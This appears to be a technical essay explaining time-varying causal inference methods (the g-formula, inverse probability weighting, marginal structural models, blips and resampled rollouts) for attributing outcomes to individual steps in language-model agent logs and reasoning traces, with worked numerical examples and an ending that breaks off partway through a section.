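The same adjustment gives the wrong answer for reading the documentation, which has no effect once the message and the testing decision are fixed. A regression on reading, the message and testing would show no benefit from reading, and the team might remove that step to save time. Removing it would lower the success rate by 0.152 under the agent's usual testing rule. Leaving the message out of the regression makes reading look somewhat useful again, but it also makes testing look harmful again.

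The adjustment is more misleading if something unrecorded affects both the message and success. Suppose half of the tasks are hard. After reading, an error appears on 40% of hard tasks and no easy ones; without reading, it appears on 80% of hard tasks and 40% of easy ones. The overall error rates are still 0.2 and 0.6, but every run with an error after reading is on a hard task, compared with two-thirds of the runs with an error and no reading. Among runs without an error, 37.5% are on hard tasks after reading and 25% without it. Whichever message the team holds fixed, the runs with reading have a larger share of hard tasks, so reading looks harmful although it prevents errors on both kinds of task.

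### Deriving the g-formula

Robins's g-formula uses the message differently for the two decisions, in one calculation. To estimate the effect of testing, the analyst must compare runs with the same message, because the message influenced the decision to test. The analyst must let the message vary as reading would change it when estimating the effect of reading.

Write Y(a₁, a₂) for the outcome of a run if the investigator sets the first decision to a₁ and the second to a₂. The agent's first decision in the example is a coin flip, so runs in which it happened to choose a₁ are representative of all runs:

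E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = E[Y(a₁, a₂) | A₁ = a₁]

The next line splits these runs by the message l that appeared:

= Σₗ P(L = l | A₁ = a₁) · E[Y(a₁, a₂) | A₁ = a₁, L = l]

Among runs with the same first decision and the same message, the decision to test is again due to chance. The analyst can therefore restrict the average to runs in which the agent made the decision a₂. In those runs the investigator's sequence is the one that actually occurred, so Y(a₁, a₂) is simply the recorded outcome:

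= Σₗ P(L = l | A₁ = a₁) · E[Y | A₁ = a₁, L = l, A₂ = a₂]

Every term in the last line is a frequency the team can compute from its logs. For reading followed by testing, the result is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82.

| Decisions | Success rate in the logs | Success rate from the g-formula |
|---|---|---|
| reads, tests | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| reads, skips tests | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| skips reading, tests | 0.56 | 0.66 |
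| skips both | 0.64 | 0.44 |

In the raw logs, taking both precautions appears only about 6 points better than taking neither, but the true difference is 38 points. The adjusted regression would attribute 18 of those points to testing and none to reading.

The lecture notes *Time-varying confounding* contain the same two-decision formula. The formula also works when task difficulty is hidden, as long as the agent learns about it only from what the log records. The average outcome in the last line must then use only runs with the same first decision, because runs with and without reading contain different proportions of hard tasks.

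For T decisions, let l₁ be the task and let each later lₜ be what the agent observes before decision t. The formula becomes

E[Y(a₁, …, a_T)] = Σ E[Y | l₁, a₁, …, l_T, a_T] · Πₜ P(lₜ | l₁, a₁, …, lₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

where the sum covers every possible sequence of observations and the product runs over all T decisions. The ordinary probability of a trajectory would also include the chance that the agent's policy picks each action. Those factors are missing here because the investigator sets the actions. If the investigator sets only one decision, the factors for the other decisions stay in. If the question is how a different policy would perform, that policy's probabilities take their place.

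### Consistency and positivity in language models

The derivation used three assumptions. Consistency means that a step has the same consequences whether an investigator forces it or the model takes it on its own. Sequential exchangeability means that each decision is as good as random given the recorded history. Positivity means that every decision under study has a nonzero probability after every relevant history.

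Consistency is easier to satisfy for text than for medical treatment. If a model's only input is text, a sentence that an experimenter pastes in has the same effect as an identical sentence that the model wrote. Consistency is harder to satisfy when one value of the variable covers several different actions. "Runs the tests" could mean one quick check or an hour-long suite, and forcing one of these reveals little about the effect of the other. Actions also have effects outside the text. If an experimenter pastes in a command with an invented result, the model reads a plausible history, but the files on the machine have not changed.

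In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) avoid this by executing each substituted command and inserting its real output. Their agent searches a code repository for the files involved in a reported bug. To check that its environment gave repeatable results, they reran 100 actions three times each and got identical outputs.

*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that one run must not affect another. Agents that write to the same database or share a server's request limit would violate this condition.

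The weakest assumption is positivity, which holds in the example because the agent always tests with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. A model at temperature zero almost always takes the same step after the same history, so its logs contain nothing to compare that step with. Top-p sampling has a similar effect at higher temperatures because it gives many tokens zero probability. He et al. redrew the next action four to six times at each of ten points in three runs, and at five of the points every draw gave the same kind of action. So few draws cannot show that other kinds of action are impossible at those points, but logs of ordinary size would seldom contain them.

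An experimenter who can run the agent doesn't need its actions to vary on their own. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an agent that always chose its most likely next token. They gave it an outdated observation, then continued from the same state with and without an extra action that fetched the current observation. That agent's logs alone could not have shown the effect of the extra action.

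### Is every step already a randomized experiment?

In medicine, sequential exchangeability is usually the hardest assumption to defend. An analyst has to argue that the records contain everything that influenced the doctor's decision and also affects the patient's outcome. Hernán and Robins describe the ideal alternative, a sequentially randomized experiment, in which investigators assign treatment at random at every visit, with probabilities that may depend on the recorded history. They note that such experiments are rare.

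A language model may run a randomized experiment every time it produces text. The sampler draws each token from the model's probabilities using a random number that is unrelated to the task's difficulty or to anything that happens later. So if runs have exactly the same input, only chance separates those in which the agent tests from those in which it doesn't, up to the point where it makes that choice.

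He and colleagues turn this into a proof. They assume that the recorded history determines the model's entire input, that the sampler's noise is independent of everything else, and that the environment's response depends only on the action, the repository and the environment's own noise. Then the average outcome after forcing an action equals the average outcome in runs where the model chose that action after the same history. They identify this as a one-step g-formula and point out that exchangeability, usually the harder condition to satisfy, follows from the setup, so the main obstacle is positivity. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), which uses a controller to choose the type of each reasoning step, proposes similar methods for future work and notes that letting the controller choose at random would make the exchangeability assumption unnecessary.

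The argument is sound, but the model's choice is random only given the exact input, and an input of several thousand tokens almost never occurs twice in a set of logs. To find comparable runs, an analyst has to group similar histories, for example all those with an error message. If the agent tests more often after serious errors, and serious errors make failure more likely, testing will still look worse within that group than it is. The log contains the information needed to prevent this, but grouping the histories this way discards it.

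Some APIs return the log-probability of each token. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) points out that a chat service can save these with its answers, although the probability of any particular answer is very small. But an agent can run the same tests with many different commands, so the probability that it runs them is the sum of the probabilities of all those commands. Estimating this sum usually requires resampling the step many times from the same input.

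#### Missing and shortened context

He and colleagues treat the shortening of a long conversation as a failure of exchangeability, because the log then lacks something that influenced the action. Whether the log lacks it depends on what the harness saves. Suppose the harness has a model write a summary that includes the remark that the tests are unreliable, and saves the original conversation but not the summary. The remark makes the agent skip the tests at this step and at later ones. The analyst would blame the first skipped test for harm that the later ones caused, and could not use the log to separate their effects.

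If the harness saves the exact shortened input, the next step is still a random draw given that input, because dropped text can influence the choice only through what remains in the context. This is also true of simple truncation. For earlier steps, the analyst also needs the inputs that the model read at those steps. Reasoning that a provider hides from the user can cause the same bias as an unsaved summary if it stays in the context and influences several later actions.

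No run in He and colleagues' main experiment triggered a summary, so they did not measure the size of this problem. They suggest randomly choosing whether the harness shortens the context at a fixed point in the run, so that researchers could estimate the effect of the shortening itself.

#### Causes from before the log begins

A log may also start too late to include a system prompt, a stored note about the user or an instruction from an earlier session, any of which can influence every decision in a run. If an operator tells the agent, in an unrecorded prompt, to be careful whenever a task looks difficult, careful behavior will correlate with failure, and the log will not show why.

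The choice of model is another such cause. In the logs that Chen and colleagues examined, GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the problems and wrote test files for 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote test files for 97.6%. An analyst who pooled the two sets of logs without recording the model would find a misleading association between testing and failure. Runs of the same model share the same weights, so the weights cannot cause differences between those runs.

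Many facts that the agent may not know, such as how hard a task is or what an unopened file contains, do not bias the comparison. They bias it only if they influence the agent's choice by a route that the log does not record. A program that tries several actions and keeps the one that eventually passes the tests creates such a route, because it selects the recorded action partly by its outcome. The recorded action is then no longer an independent draw.

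#### Letting the harness flip the coin

Sawarni and colleagues state that ordinary benchmark runs cannot by themselves show the effect of intervening in an agent's work. They study interventions from outside, such as reviewing a customer-service agent's proposed tool call before it takes effect. If no run includes a review, there are no reviewed cases to compare against, however complete the logs are. This does not contradict He and colleagues, who ask what happens when the agent itself takes a different action.

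Their harness therefore flips a fair coin at each eligible point to decide whether to intervene. Exchangeability then holds by design, even if the model's context and internal state remain hidden. But a team has to collect new runs, and those runs measure the effect of reviewing an action, not of the agent choosing a different one.

### Running the model forward instead of fitting it

The g-formula is a weighted average over all possible futures. Even two possible observations at each of 20 steps give about a million sequences to add up, and an agent's observations are whole pages of text, which give far more. Statisticians therefore estimate the average by simulation. They draw an observation, set the next action, and repeat until the run ends, then average the outcomes of many runs.

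In medicine, the simulation needs fitted models of how patients change over time, because nobody can restart a patient from the same point. *A plug-in estimator of the non-iterative conditional expectation g-formula* (2026) explains that analysts usually fit a regression for each variable and insert the results into the formula.

With a language model, the investigator can often run the process itself. The link from He and colleagues' one-step result to whole rollouts (runs continued from a chosen point) takes three lines of reasoning:

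1. After the investigator forces an action, the real environment produces the next observation with exactly the probability P(lₜ | history) that the g-formula requires.
2. If the investigator leaves later decisions to the agent, the real model picks each action with exactly its probability under the policy.
3. Each complete future therefore appears with the weight that the g-formula gives it, so the average outcome of the rollouts converges to the formula's result.

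The investigator would force the coding agent to read the documentation in one set of runs, prevent it from doing so in another, and subtract the second success rate from the first. With enough runs, the difference approaches the total effect of 0.152. The investigator does not need to model the error messages or even record them.

This procedure requires consistency, and the run must start from the true history, including the files. It does not require exchangeability or positivity under the agent's own policy, because the investigator chooses the action. For a reasoning trace without tools, the text is the whole state, so the model and its sampling settings are enough to continue it. The same is true of a diffusion sampler, whose state is the current array, the prompt and the step number.

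Rollouts replace errors in a fitted model with chance error, which can be large. With eight runs per setting, the standard error of the estimated effect of reading would be 0.23, larger than the effect itself. Reducing it to a quarter of the effect would take about 300 runs per setting. He and colleagues replayed eight continuations from each of 190 points in their agent's runs, and none of the 190 estimated step effects was statistically significant after they corrected for multiple testing.

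### When a substitute stands in for the model or the environment

Investigators often can't use the real system. They may have lost access to the exact model version, or the tools may send emails or charge customers. If they use a substitute, the procedure becomes g-computation with a fitted model again, and the estimate depends on how well the substitute matches the original.

Suppose the team replaces the coding agent's real environment with a simulator. The simulator correctly produces errors in 20% of runs when the agent reads, but when the agent doesn't read, it produces them in only 30% of runs instead of 60%. The estimated effect of reading then falls from 0.152 to 0.038. More rollouts would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

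Replacing the model causes a different error. If the substitute never runs tests, the estimated effect of reading becomes 0.24, which is the controlled direct effect of reading when no tests are run. This error occurs only when the experimenter leaves some decisions to the substitute. If the experimenter sets both reading and testing, the estimate is still correct because the substitute decides nothing and the environment is real.

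Small errors matter more in long runs. If a simulator produces the right tool result 99% of the time, independently at each step, about 39% of 50-step runs will contain at least one wrong result. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) warns that the g-formula requires a correct model of every intermediate distribution and that errors compound over long rollouts. *DeepBlip* (2025) raises the same concern about G-Net, a neural network that estimates treatment effects by averaging 50 simulated trajectories.

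Hernán and colleagues note that fitted versions of the g-formula have no single parameter that represents the absence of an effect, so it is hard to tell whether the data are compatible with a treatment that does nothing. Rollouts of the real system avoid this problem because, if a decision has no effect on success, the two sets of runs have the same true success rate and any difference between their observed rates is due to chance.

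One of the benchmark tests that Sawarni and colleagues use replaces real customers with simulated ones. Their randomization gives valid estimates of the effect of reviewing a tool call in that setting, but real customers might react differently when the agent changes its plan after a review. To learn about real customers without experimenting on them, a company would have to use logs of past conversations. Nobody set the agent's actions in those logs, so the estimates would again depend on the assumptions about recorded context and positivity.

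## Weighting logged runs, and treating a policy as the cause

A team with only logs can compute the g-formula by modeling how the environment responds to each action. Inverse probability weighting estimates the same averages without such a model. It uses the probability of each action the agent took, which the team can often estimate by rerunning the language model on the same input.

Of 1,000 typical runs of the two-decision agent, 400 show an error message. The agent runs the tests in 440 runs, and 320 of those show the message. To correct this imbalance, the analyst weights each run by 1/p, where p is the probability of the agent's decision to test or not, given whether the message appeared.

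| Message | Decision | Runs | Successes | Weight | Weighted runs | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| error | tests | 320 | 160 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 400 | 200 |
| no error | tests | 120 | 108 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 600 | 540 |
| error | no tests | 80 | 16 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 400 | 80 |
| no error | no tests | 480 | 384 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 600 | 480 |

After weighting, 40% of the tested runs have an error, and so do 40% of the untested ones. The success rates are 740/1,000 = 0.74 with tests and 560/1,000 = 0.56 without them, the same as the true rates under each intervention. *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernán and Brumback, 2000) describes the weighted data as a pseudopopulation made of copies. Each run in which the agent tested after a clean result represents itself and four similar runs in which it skipped the tests.

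In general, dividing by the probabilities of the agent's actions leaves only the environment's probabilities, which are the ones in the g-formula:

E[Y(a₁, …, a_T)] = E[ 1{A₁ = a₁, …, A_T = a_T} · Y / Πₜ P(Aₜ | historyₜ) ]

The term 1{…} equals 1 if the agent took the whole sequence under study and 0 otherwise. For reading followed by testing, a run with an error has a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5 and a run without one has a weight of 10. The 1,000 logs contain 80 runs of each kind, with 40 successes among those with an error and 72 among those without, so the estimate is (40 × 2.5 + 72 × 10)/1,000 = 0.82. Weighting needs the same assumptions as the g-formula, but its errors come from wrong action probabilities instead of a wrong model of the environment.

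### A model of the four averages

A marginal structural model is an equation for the average outcome under each sequence of decisions. For the coding agent it is

E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = 0.44 + 0.24a₁ + 0.22a₂ − 0.08a₁a₂

A regression of success on the two decisions and their product, with weights that cover both decisions, recovers these numbers. An agent that takes neither precaution has a success rate of 0.44. Reading alone adds 0.24, which is the controlled direct effect of reading with the tests off, and testing alone adds 0.22. The product's coefficient is −0.08 because reading prevents some of the errors after which tests help most, so testing adds only 0.14 once the agent has read the documentation. The error message affects the weights but is not in the regression, so the estimated effect of reading includes the benefit of preventing errors.

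This model has four coefficients for four combinations, so it fits any set of averages. Robins and colleagues call such a model saturated. Twenty yes-or-no decisions have about a million combinations, so an analyst would need a simpler model, for example one in which success depends only on how many times the agent ran the tests. A simpler model can be wrong. Dropping the product term and fitting the coding agent's averages, with the four combinations counted equally, gives 0.46 + 0.20a₁ + 0.18a₂, which is off by 0.02 for each combination.

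Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, warn against confusing the model with the weighting. The model is an assumption about effects, while the weights depend on the probabilities of the exposures, and either can be wrong without the other. In their invented cohort of 15,000 people, two exposures together lower the true risk from 0.66 to 0.48. The raw data show a risk of 0.39 without the exposures and 0.51 with both, so the exposures appear harmful. Ordinary adjustment for the intermediate variable gives 0.59 in both cases, so they appear to have no effect. Weighting the same counts recovers the true risks of 0.66 and 0.48.

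### Stabilized weights

An analyst can often make the weights less variable by replacing the 1 in each numerator with the chance of the action given only the earlier actions. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) gives the version for two decisions. With many decisions, the stabilized weight is

SW = Πₜ P(Aₜ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁) / P(Aₜ | historyₜ)

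The coding agent reads the documentation by coin flip, so the first factor is always 1. It tests in 32% of the runs where it has read the documentation, but with probability 0.2 when the result is also clean. A run with reading, a clean result and tests therefore has a stabilized weight of 0.32/0.2 = 1.6 instead of 10. If each action depended only on the earlier actions and not on the rest of the history, every stabilized weight would be 1.

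The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of how much precision is lost by weighting. By this measure, 1,000 runs of the coding agent are equivalent to about 640 equally weighted runs with the original weights and 690 with stabilized ones. Stabilizing the weights doesn't help in a saturated model, because the new numerator is the same for every run with the same decisions and cancels from their average. Stabilizing matters more for simpler models, and Robins and colleagues note that for an exposure measured on a continuous scale, the unstabilized weights have infinite variance.

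### Why long runs defeat weighting

Even after stabilizing, a run's weight is still the product of its steps' weights. Suppose a run has 100 steps whose weights are independent, each with a mean of 1 and a mean square (second moment) of 1.1. These weights are mild, for instance 0.68 or 1.32 with equal chance. The mean of the product is still 1, but its second moment is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. Dividing the number of runs by this second moment gives the effective sample size, which is about 70 for a million logged runs.

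In that example, a run with 50 weights of each size has a total weight of only about 0.005. The average total weight stays at 1 because a few very rare runs have enormous weights. A sample of ordinary size will probably contain none of the largest weights, and the run with the largest weight in the sample will dominate the estimate.

The growth is faster when the history strongly influences each action. The coding agent's testing decision has a stabilized weight with a second moment of 1.45, so with 20 independent decisions like it, about 1,700 weighted runs would be only as informative as one unweighted run. It would be hopeless to treat each token of a reasoning trace as a decision.

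*DeepBlip* reports that multiplying the probabilities causes substantial instability even with the usual truncation of weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles. Truncation also introduces bias, because the runs with the largest weights represent the situations that the logs contain least often. *From Cumulative Weights to Marginal Density Ratios* (2026) describes methods that choose the weights to balance the recorded confounders, but at least one of these methods still multiplies weights across visits.

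Analysts can instead combine weighting with a model of the outcome. With enough data, this "doubly robust" estimate is correct if either the action probabilities or the outcome model is correct. Analysts can also study only the last few decisions before an outcome, which shortens the product of probability ratios but answers a narrower question.

### Actions that the sampler excludes

A rare action gets a large weight, but an action that never occurs leaves no runs to weight. Suppose a single token decides whether the agent tests, and the model gives testing a probability of 0.04 after a clean result. With a top-p of 0.95, the sampler keeps only the token for skipping, because its probability of 0.96 already exceeds the threshold. The logs then contain no tested runs with a clean result. If the agent still tests after 80% of errors, every remaining tested run has a weight of 1.25, and the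 weighted success rate of these runs is 0.50 instead of 0.74. The individual weights look normal, so the warning sign is their sum, which is 400 instead of the expected 1,000.

Top-p also rescales the surviving probabilities to add up to 1, and the weights must use the rescaled values. If the log contains the original probabilities, and the surviving tokens held 0.95 of the total probability at each of 100 positions, the computed weight is about 169 times too large.

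Even without top-p, exact texts rarely repeat. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, use the example of an instructor who wants a course description that attracts students. Almost every description in a university's records occurs once, so the records have no comparison group for any particular wording. Wibisono and Wang instead study features of the text, such as its formality, and require that descriptions with and without the feature both be common among similar courses.

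Grouping can restore positivity and cause confounding at the same time. Suppose the coding agent makes an error in 400 runs, half of them serious, and it always tests after a serious error but only 60% of the time after a minor one. The logs then contain no untested runs with a serious error, so the effect of testing after one is unknown. Merging all errors into one category makes the chance of testing 0.8, and positivity appears to hold. But the merged data compare 80 untested runs, all with minor errors, with 320 tested runs, of which 200 have serious errors. Suppose tested runs succeed 75% of the time after a minor error and 35% after a serious one, and untested runs succeed 20% of the time. The merged data then show a benefit of 0.30, while the benefit after a minor error is 0.55.

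In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) derive the general condition for a summary of a conversation's history to be sufficient. Among histories with the same summary, the choice of the next message must be unrelated to how the conversation would turn out under each message. A coarser summary gives the analyst more comparisons but makes this condition harder to satisfy.

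Another way to avoid impossible comparisons is to study a small change in how often the agent acts. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, adapt an intervention that multiplies the odds of an action by a chosen number δ. In its basic form, an action with probability p gets the new probability

q = δp / (δp + 1 − p)

With δ = 2, the coding agent's chance of testing rises from 0.8 to 0.89 after an error and from 0.2 to 0.33 without one. Its success rate rises from 0.668 to 0.687. If the agent never tests after some history, q is also zero there, so the analyst needs no data on testing after that history. No step's weight can exceed 2, but the product of the weights still grows with the length of the run. For a fair coin flip, doubling the odds gives weights of 4/3 and 2/3, with a second moment of about 1.11. Making this modest change at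 100 such decisions is slightly worse than the earlier example.

### Rules that depend on the history

A marginal structural model for fixed sequences leaves out the benefit an adaptive agent gets from choosing actions based on earlier results. Without reading, the coding agent tests in 56% of runs. If it chose those runs at random, its overall success rate would be 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.22 = 0.563. Its actual rate is 0.592 because it tests mostly after errors, when tests help most. Measuring that benefit requires treating the agent's rule for when to test as the cause.

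A dynamic treatment regime is a rule d = (d₁, …, d_T) in which each dₜ maps the history before decision t to an action. For an agent, this is a deterministic policy. Robins developed the theory of these rules from the 1980s on, and Susan Murphy's *Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2003) addressed how to find the best one. The value of a regime is E[Y(d)], the average outcome if every run follows it.

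Suppose running the tests lowers the reward by 0.15, where a success is worth 1, and the agent still decides whether to read by coin flip.

| Rule for testing | Success rate | Average cost of tests | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| never | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 |
| only after an error | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| the agent's own random rule | 0.668 | 0.066 | 0.602 |

A test raises the chance of success by 0.3 after an error and by 0.1 without one. Only the 0.3 gain exceeds the penalty for testing, so it is best to test only after an error. Under this rule, reading raises the value from 0.53 to 0.71. The best regime for the whole run is therefore to read first and then test only after an error. An analyst can find this regime by working backward, choosing the best last action for each history and then the best earlier action given that later choice.

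Weighting can estimate a regime's value from logs by using only the runs that followed it. Of 1,000 logged runs, 800 followed the rule of testing only after an error, and each has a weight of 1.25. Of those 800 runs, 544 succeeded, so the rule's estimated value is 544 × 1.25/1,000 = 0.68. This value is easier to estimate than the effect of always testing, because the rule resembles what the agent already does. But if the agent followed a rule 80% of the time at each of 20 steps, only about 1% of its runs would follow it throughout.

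*Information Borrowing from Partially Compatible Trajectories for Estimation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Si, Stephens and Moodie, 2025) argues that discarding a run for one small departure from the policy wastes data. One of its two methods gives such runs partial weight, and the other allows departures when a patient's measurements lie near the threshold at which the rule would change the treatment. Partial weight adds some bias but reduces variance, and the method reduces that weight as the sample grows so that the bias vanishes in the limit. For an agent, the bias depends on what the departure did, since a single command that deletes a file may change everything after it.

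### Blips and advantages

An investigator who wants to know about one decision can condition on the history before it. Structural nested models, which Robins and colleagues describe as the alternative to marginal structural models, have a term for this effect, the blip. For an action a after a history h, the blip is the average change in the outcome from taking a instead of a reference action, written 0, when all later decisions take the reference action:

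blip(h, a) = E[Y(past actions, a, 0, …, 0) − Y(past actions, 0, 0, …, 0) | h]

The blip of testing is 0.3 after an error and 0.1 without one. The blip of reading is 0.24, which assumes that the agent then skips the tests, the reference choice for that later decision. If the agent instead follows its usual testing rule, the effect of reading is 0.152. Anyone reporting a blip therefore needs to say what the agent is assumed to do afterward.

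Analysts estimate blips by g-estimation. They search for an effect that, when subtracted from the outcomes of runs where the decision was made, leaves the outcome unrelated to the decision among runs with the same history. After an error, tested runs succeed at a rate of 0.5 and untested runs at 0.2. Subtracting 0.3 from the outcome of every tested run makes the two averages equal, so the estimate is 0.3.

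Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from rewards, has a closely related quantity. The value of a history, V(h), is the expected outcome if the run continues from h under the same policy. Q(h, a) is the expected outcome if the next action is a and the policy makes the later decisions. The advantage of an action is Q(h, a) − V(h), which compares it with the policy's average action instead of a fixed reference. If the blip lets the policy continue too, the two are related by

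blip(h, a) = advantage(h, a) − advantage(h, 0)

The coding agent's value after an error is 0.44. Testing has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.44 = 0.06 and skipping has one of 0.2 − 0.44 = −0.24, a difference of 0.3. Testing's advantage is small only because the agent already tests in 80% of these situations. Someone who ranked steps by advantage alone could conclude that testing hardly matters, although preventing it would lower the success rate from 0.44 to 0.20.

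The match helps an investigator who can run the agent, because they can estimate Q and V directly by continuing many runs from the same history. Both values are still averages over runs with that history, and dividing one run's outcome among its steps requires further rules.

### Stimulating neurons only when the animal approaches

Neuroscientists face the same feedback in optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically modified neurons on or off. In a closed-loop experiment, the laser responds to the animal's behavior. Loewinger, Levis and Pereira (2024), in *Nonparametric Causal Inference for Optogenetics*, give the example of testing whether stimulation reduces lever pressing when the laser can fire only as a mouse approaches the lever. Approaching makes both stimulation and pressing more likely, and earlier stimulation can change how often the mouse approaches. Approaching the lever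 therefore has the same role as the error message in the coding example.

A common analysis compares animals whose neurons respond to the light with control animals whose neurons do not. Loewinger and colleagues show that the two groups can press the lever equally often even when the laser has a large immediate effect. For example, control mice might approach on 40% of trials and press on half of those, which is 20% of all trials. If stimulation halves the chance of pressing after an approach but makes later approaches twice as common, the stimulated mice end up approaching on 80% of trials and pressing on a quarter of those, which is also 20%.

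Their method keeps the recorded stimulation up to a chosen trial and compares different settings for the last few trials before the outcome. This is a history-restricted marginal structural model, and its weights multiply over only those few trials. The experimenters chose the probabilities of laser stimulation, so nobody has to estimate them. The comparisons can show whether the effect of one pulse fades over later trials, and whether the effects of repeated pulses add up.

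Positivity fails because the laser never fires when the mouse stays away. Loewinger and colleagues therefore replace "always stimulate" with "stimulate whenever the mouse approaches" and compare that rule with never stimulating. For a single trial, the result is the laser's effect during an approach multiplied by the chance of an approach. An effect of −0.3 on pressing would become −0.12 if the mouse approached on 40% of trials. A harness that reviews an agent's actions only when they look risky has the same gap in its data and could use the same kind of comparison.

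The conference version, *Causal Inference in the Closed-Loop* (Levis, Loewinger and Pereira, 2024), applies the method to data from a study of dopamine and learning, revealing effects of stimulation that the standard analyses had obscured. These estimates average over the stimulation that came earlier in the experiment, so a different stimulation schedule could give different effects with the same laser and neurons.

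### Which part of a conversation had the effect

Fresh and Shin's framework concerns studies in which people talk to a chatbot and then report their political attitudes. It contains no new experiment. In their running example, researchers randomly assign people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot and measure their views of democratic institutions. Two people assigned to the uncivil chatbot may have very different conversations, since a therapist may calm the exchange down while an internet troll may make it worse.

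| Cause | Question | What the experimenter would randomize |
|---|---|---|
| assignment | What does placing people in the uncivil condition do? | the condition |
| policy | What does using one system instead of another do, averaged over the conversations it leads to? | the rule that generates the chatbot's messages |
| single message | What would follow from a different reply after this history? | the reply at that turn |
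| realized conversation | What does having this whole conversation instead of another do? | nothing available, since the person produces part of it |

An assignment can be the same as a policy, but it may also combine a policy with a particular opening message. Comparing people who had hostile conversations with people who had friendly ones does not estimate the effect of hostility, because the people helped make their conversations hostile or friendly.

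Fresh and Shin argue that the effect of a single message can remain confounded even among people with the same recorded history, because traits such as hostility affect both the conversation and the attitude measured afterward. This is too pessimistic for a chatbot whose only input is the transcript, since He and colleagues' proof for coding agents also applies to it. The concern is justified when an analyst replaces the transcript with a summary, such as a civility score.

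Fresh and Shin suggest randomizing the reply at selected turns, which gives the effect of a message only at those turns. An uncivil reply may also be longer or more emotional than a civil one, so the experiment measures the effect of the whole reply rather than incivility alone. The effect of a sentence can also depend on the conversation before it. Fresh and Shin note that "I understand your concern about democratic institutions" may seem sincere after a respectful exchange and patronizing after a dismissive one.

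### Where an argument appears in a text

Nakamura and Imai study how an argument's position in a text changes its effect. They reanalyze an experiment by Christian Fong and Justin Grimmer in which Americans read short texts about the 2019 Hong Kong protests and rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the United States should support the protesters. Nakamura and Imai focus on the argument that the United States had made a commitment to Hong Kong in a 1992 law. They use the 2,085 respondents who read two-part texts and exclude those who read three-part texts, which all contained the argument and so provided no comparison.

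The rest of the text can confound the comparison, since some surrounding arguments may be more persuasive than others. To adjust for this, Nakamura and Imai had Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, reproduce each part of the text, and they saved 4,096 internal activations for each part. A second network compressed these activations into a short summary of whatever else affected the ratings. Nakamura and Imai then varied the odds that the argument appeared in one position and kept the odds for the other position fixed.

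Changing the odds in the first position shifted the average rating noticeably, and changing them in the second shifted it much less. In simulations with texts of 5 to 10 parts and 2,000 to 5,000 readers, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. The simulated data were built to satisfy the overlap condition, so these results do not show how the method performs when one part of a text nearly determines the next.

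Respondents received their whole text at once, so nothing they thought after the first part could change the second. Feedback occurs only between parts of the text, so the problem is simpler than in a conversation or an agent's run. The experiment uses Llama's activations only to describe the text and does not measure their effects inside the model.

### Agent logs and network internals

As of December 2026, no published study appears to use marginal structural models or g-estimation to find which step in an agent's logs, or which component inside a network, caused an outcome. Reinforcement learning uses similar probability ratios, under the name importance sampling, but mainly to train and evaluate whole policies.

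The closest use of weighting on model reasoning, in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026), corrects for a different problem. Tests of whether written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it determines the answer, often include only problems that the model solved. Problems with more editable steps are less likely to be solved, so the paper weights each solved problem by the inverse of its estimated chance of being solved, given the number of steps.

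The true faithfulness rate over all problems was known to be 0.507. Among the solved problems alone the rate was about 0.58, and weighting lowered it only to 0.564, which removed 23% of the gap. Estimating the chance of success separately for each number of steps removed 34%. The weights were moderate, with a maximum of 3.83, so instability does not explain the remaining error. The number of steps evidently captures only part of the connection between correctness and faithfulness, and an analyst without the true rate could not have seen this from the weights.

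## Changing a reasoning step and letting the model continue

Weighting logged runs fails on reasoning traces, but anyone who can run the model can restart it from any point in a trace. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or corrupted it and checked whether the answer changed. Resampling instead draws the replacement step from the model itself and has it continue reasoning from there.

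### From rollouts to an importance score

Bogdan and colleagues score a sentence Sᵢ in a trace as follows:

1. Keep the prompt and the sentences before Sᵢ, and let the model write the rest 100 times. Each of these rollouts has some new sentence Tᵢ in place of Sᵢ.
2. Keep Sᵢ as well, and let the model write the rest 100 times.
3. Discard the rollouts from the first set in which Tᵢ means roughly the same as Sᵢ.
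4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

A′ is the answer without the sentence, A is the answer with it, and ≉ means "is not similar to". The KL divergence D_KL is the sum of p′(a) · ln(p′(a)/p(a)) over all answers a, where p′ is the first distribution and p the second, and it is zero when the two match. A small language model turns each sentence into a vector, and two sentences count as similar if the cosine of the angle between their vectors exceeds 0.8, the median cosine between original and redrawn sentences.

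The coding agent shows why step 3 is needed. If an experimenter redraws the agent's decision to test after an error, most redraws repeat that decision, which is also why testing had such a small advantage. The divergence is only 0.007 over all the redraws, but 0.193, about 27 times as large, over only the rollouts in which the agent skips the tests.

If nine redraws in ten repeat the original sentence, the filter leaves only 10 of the 100 rollouts, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores become unreliable at about that point. Noise also pushes the score upward, since a divergence can't be negative. Two samples of 100 from the same fifty-fifty distribution have an average divergence of about 0.01, which rises to about 0.055 if one sample has only 10.

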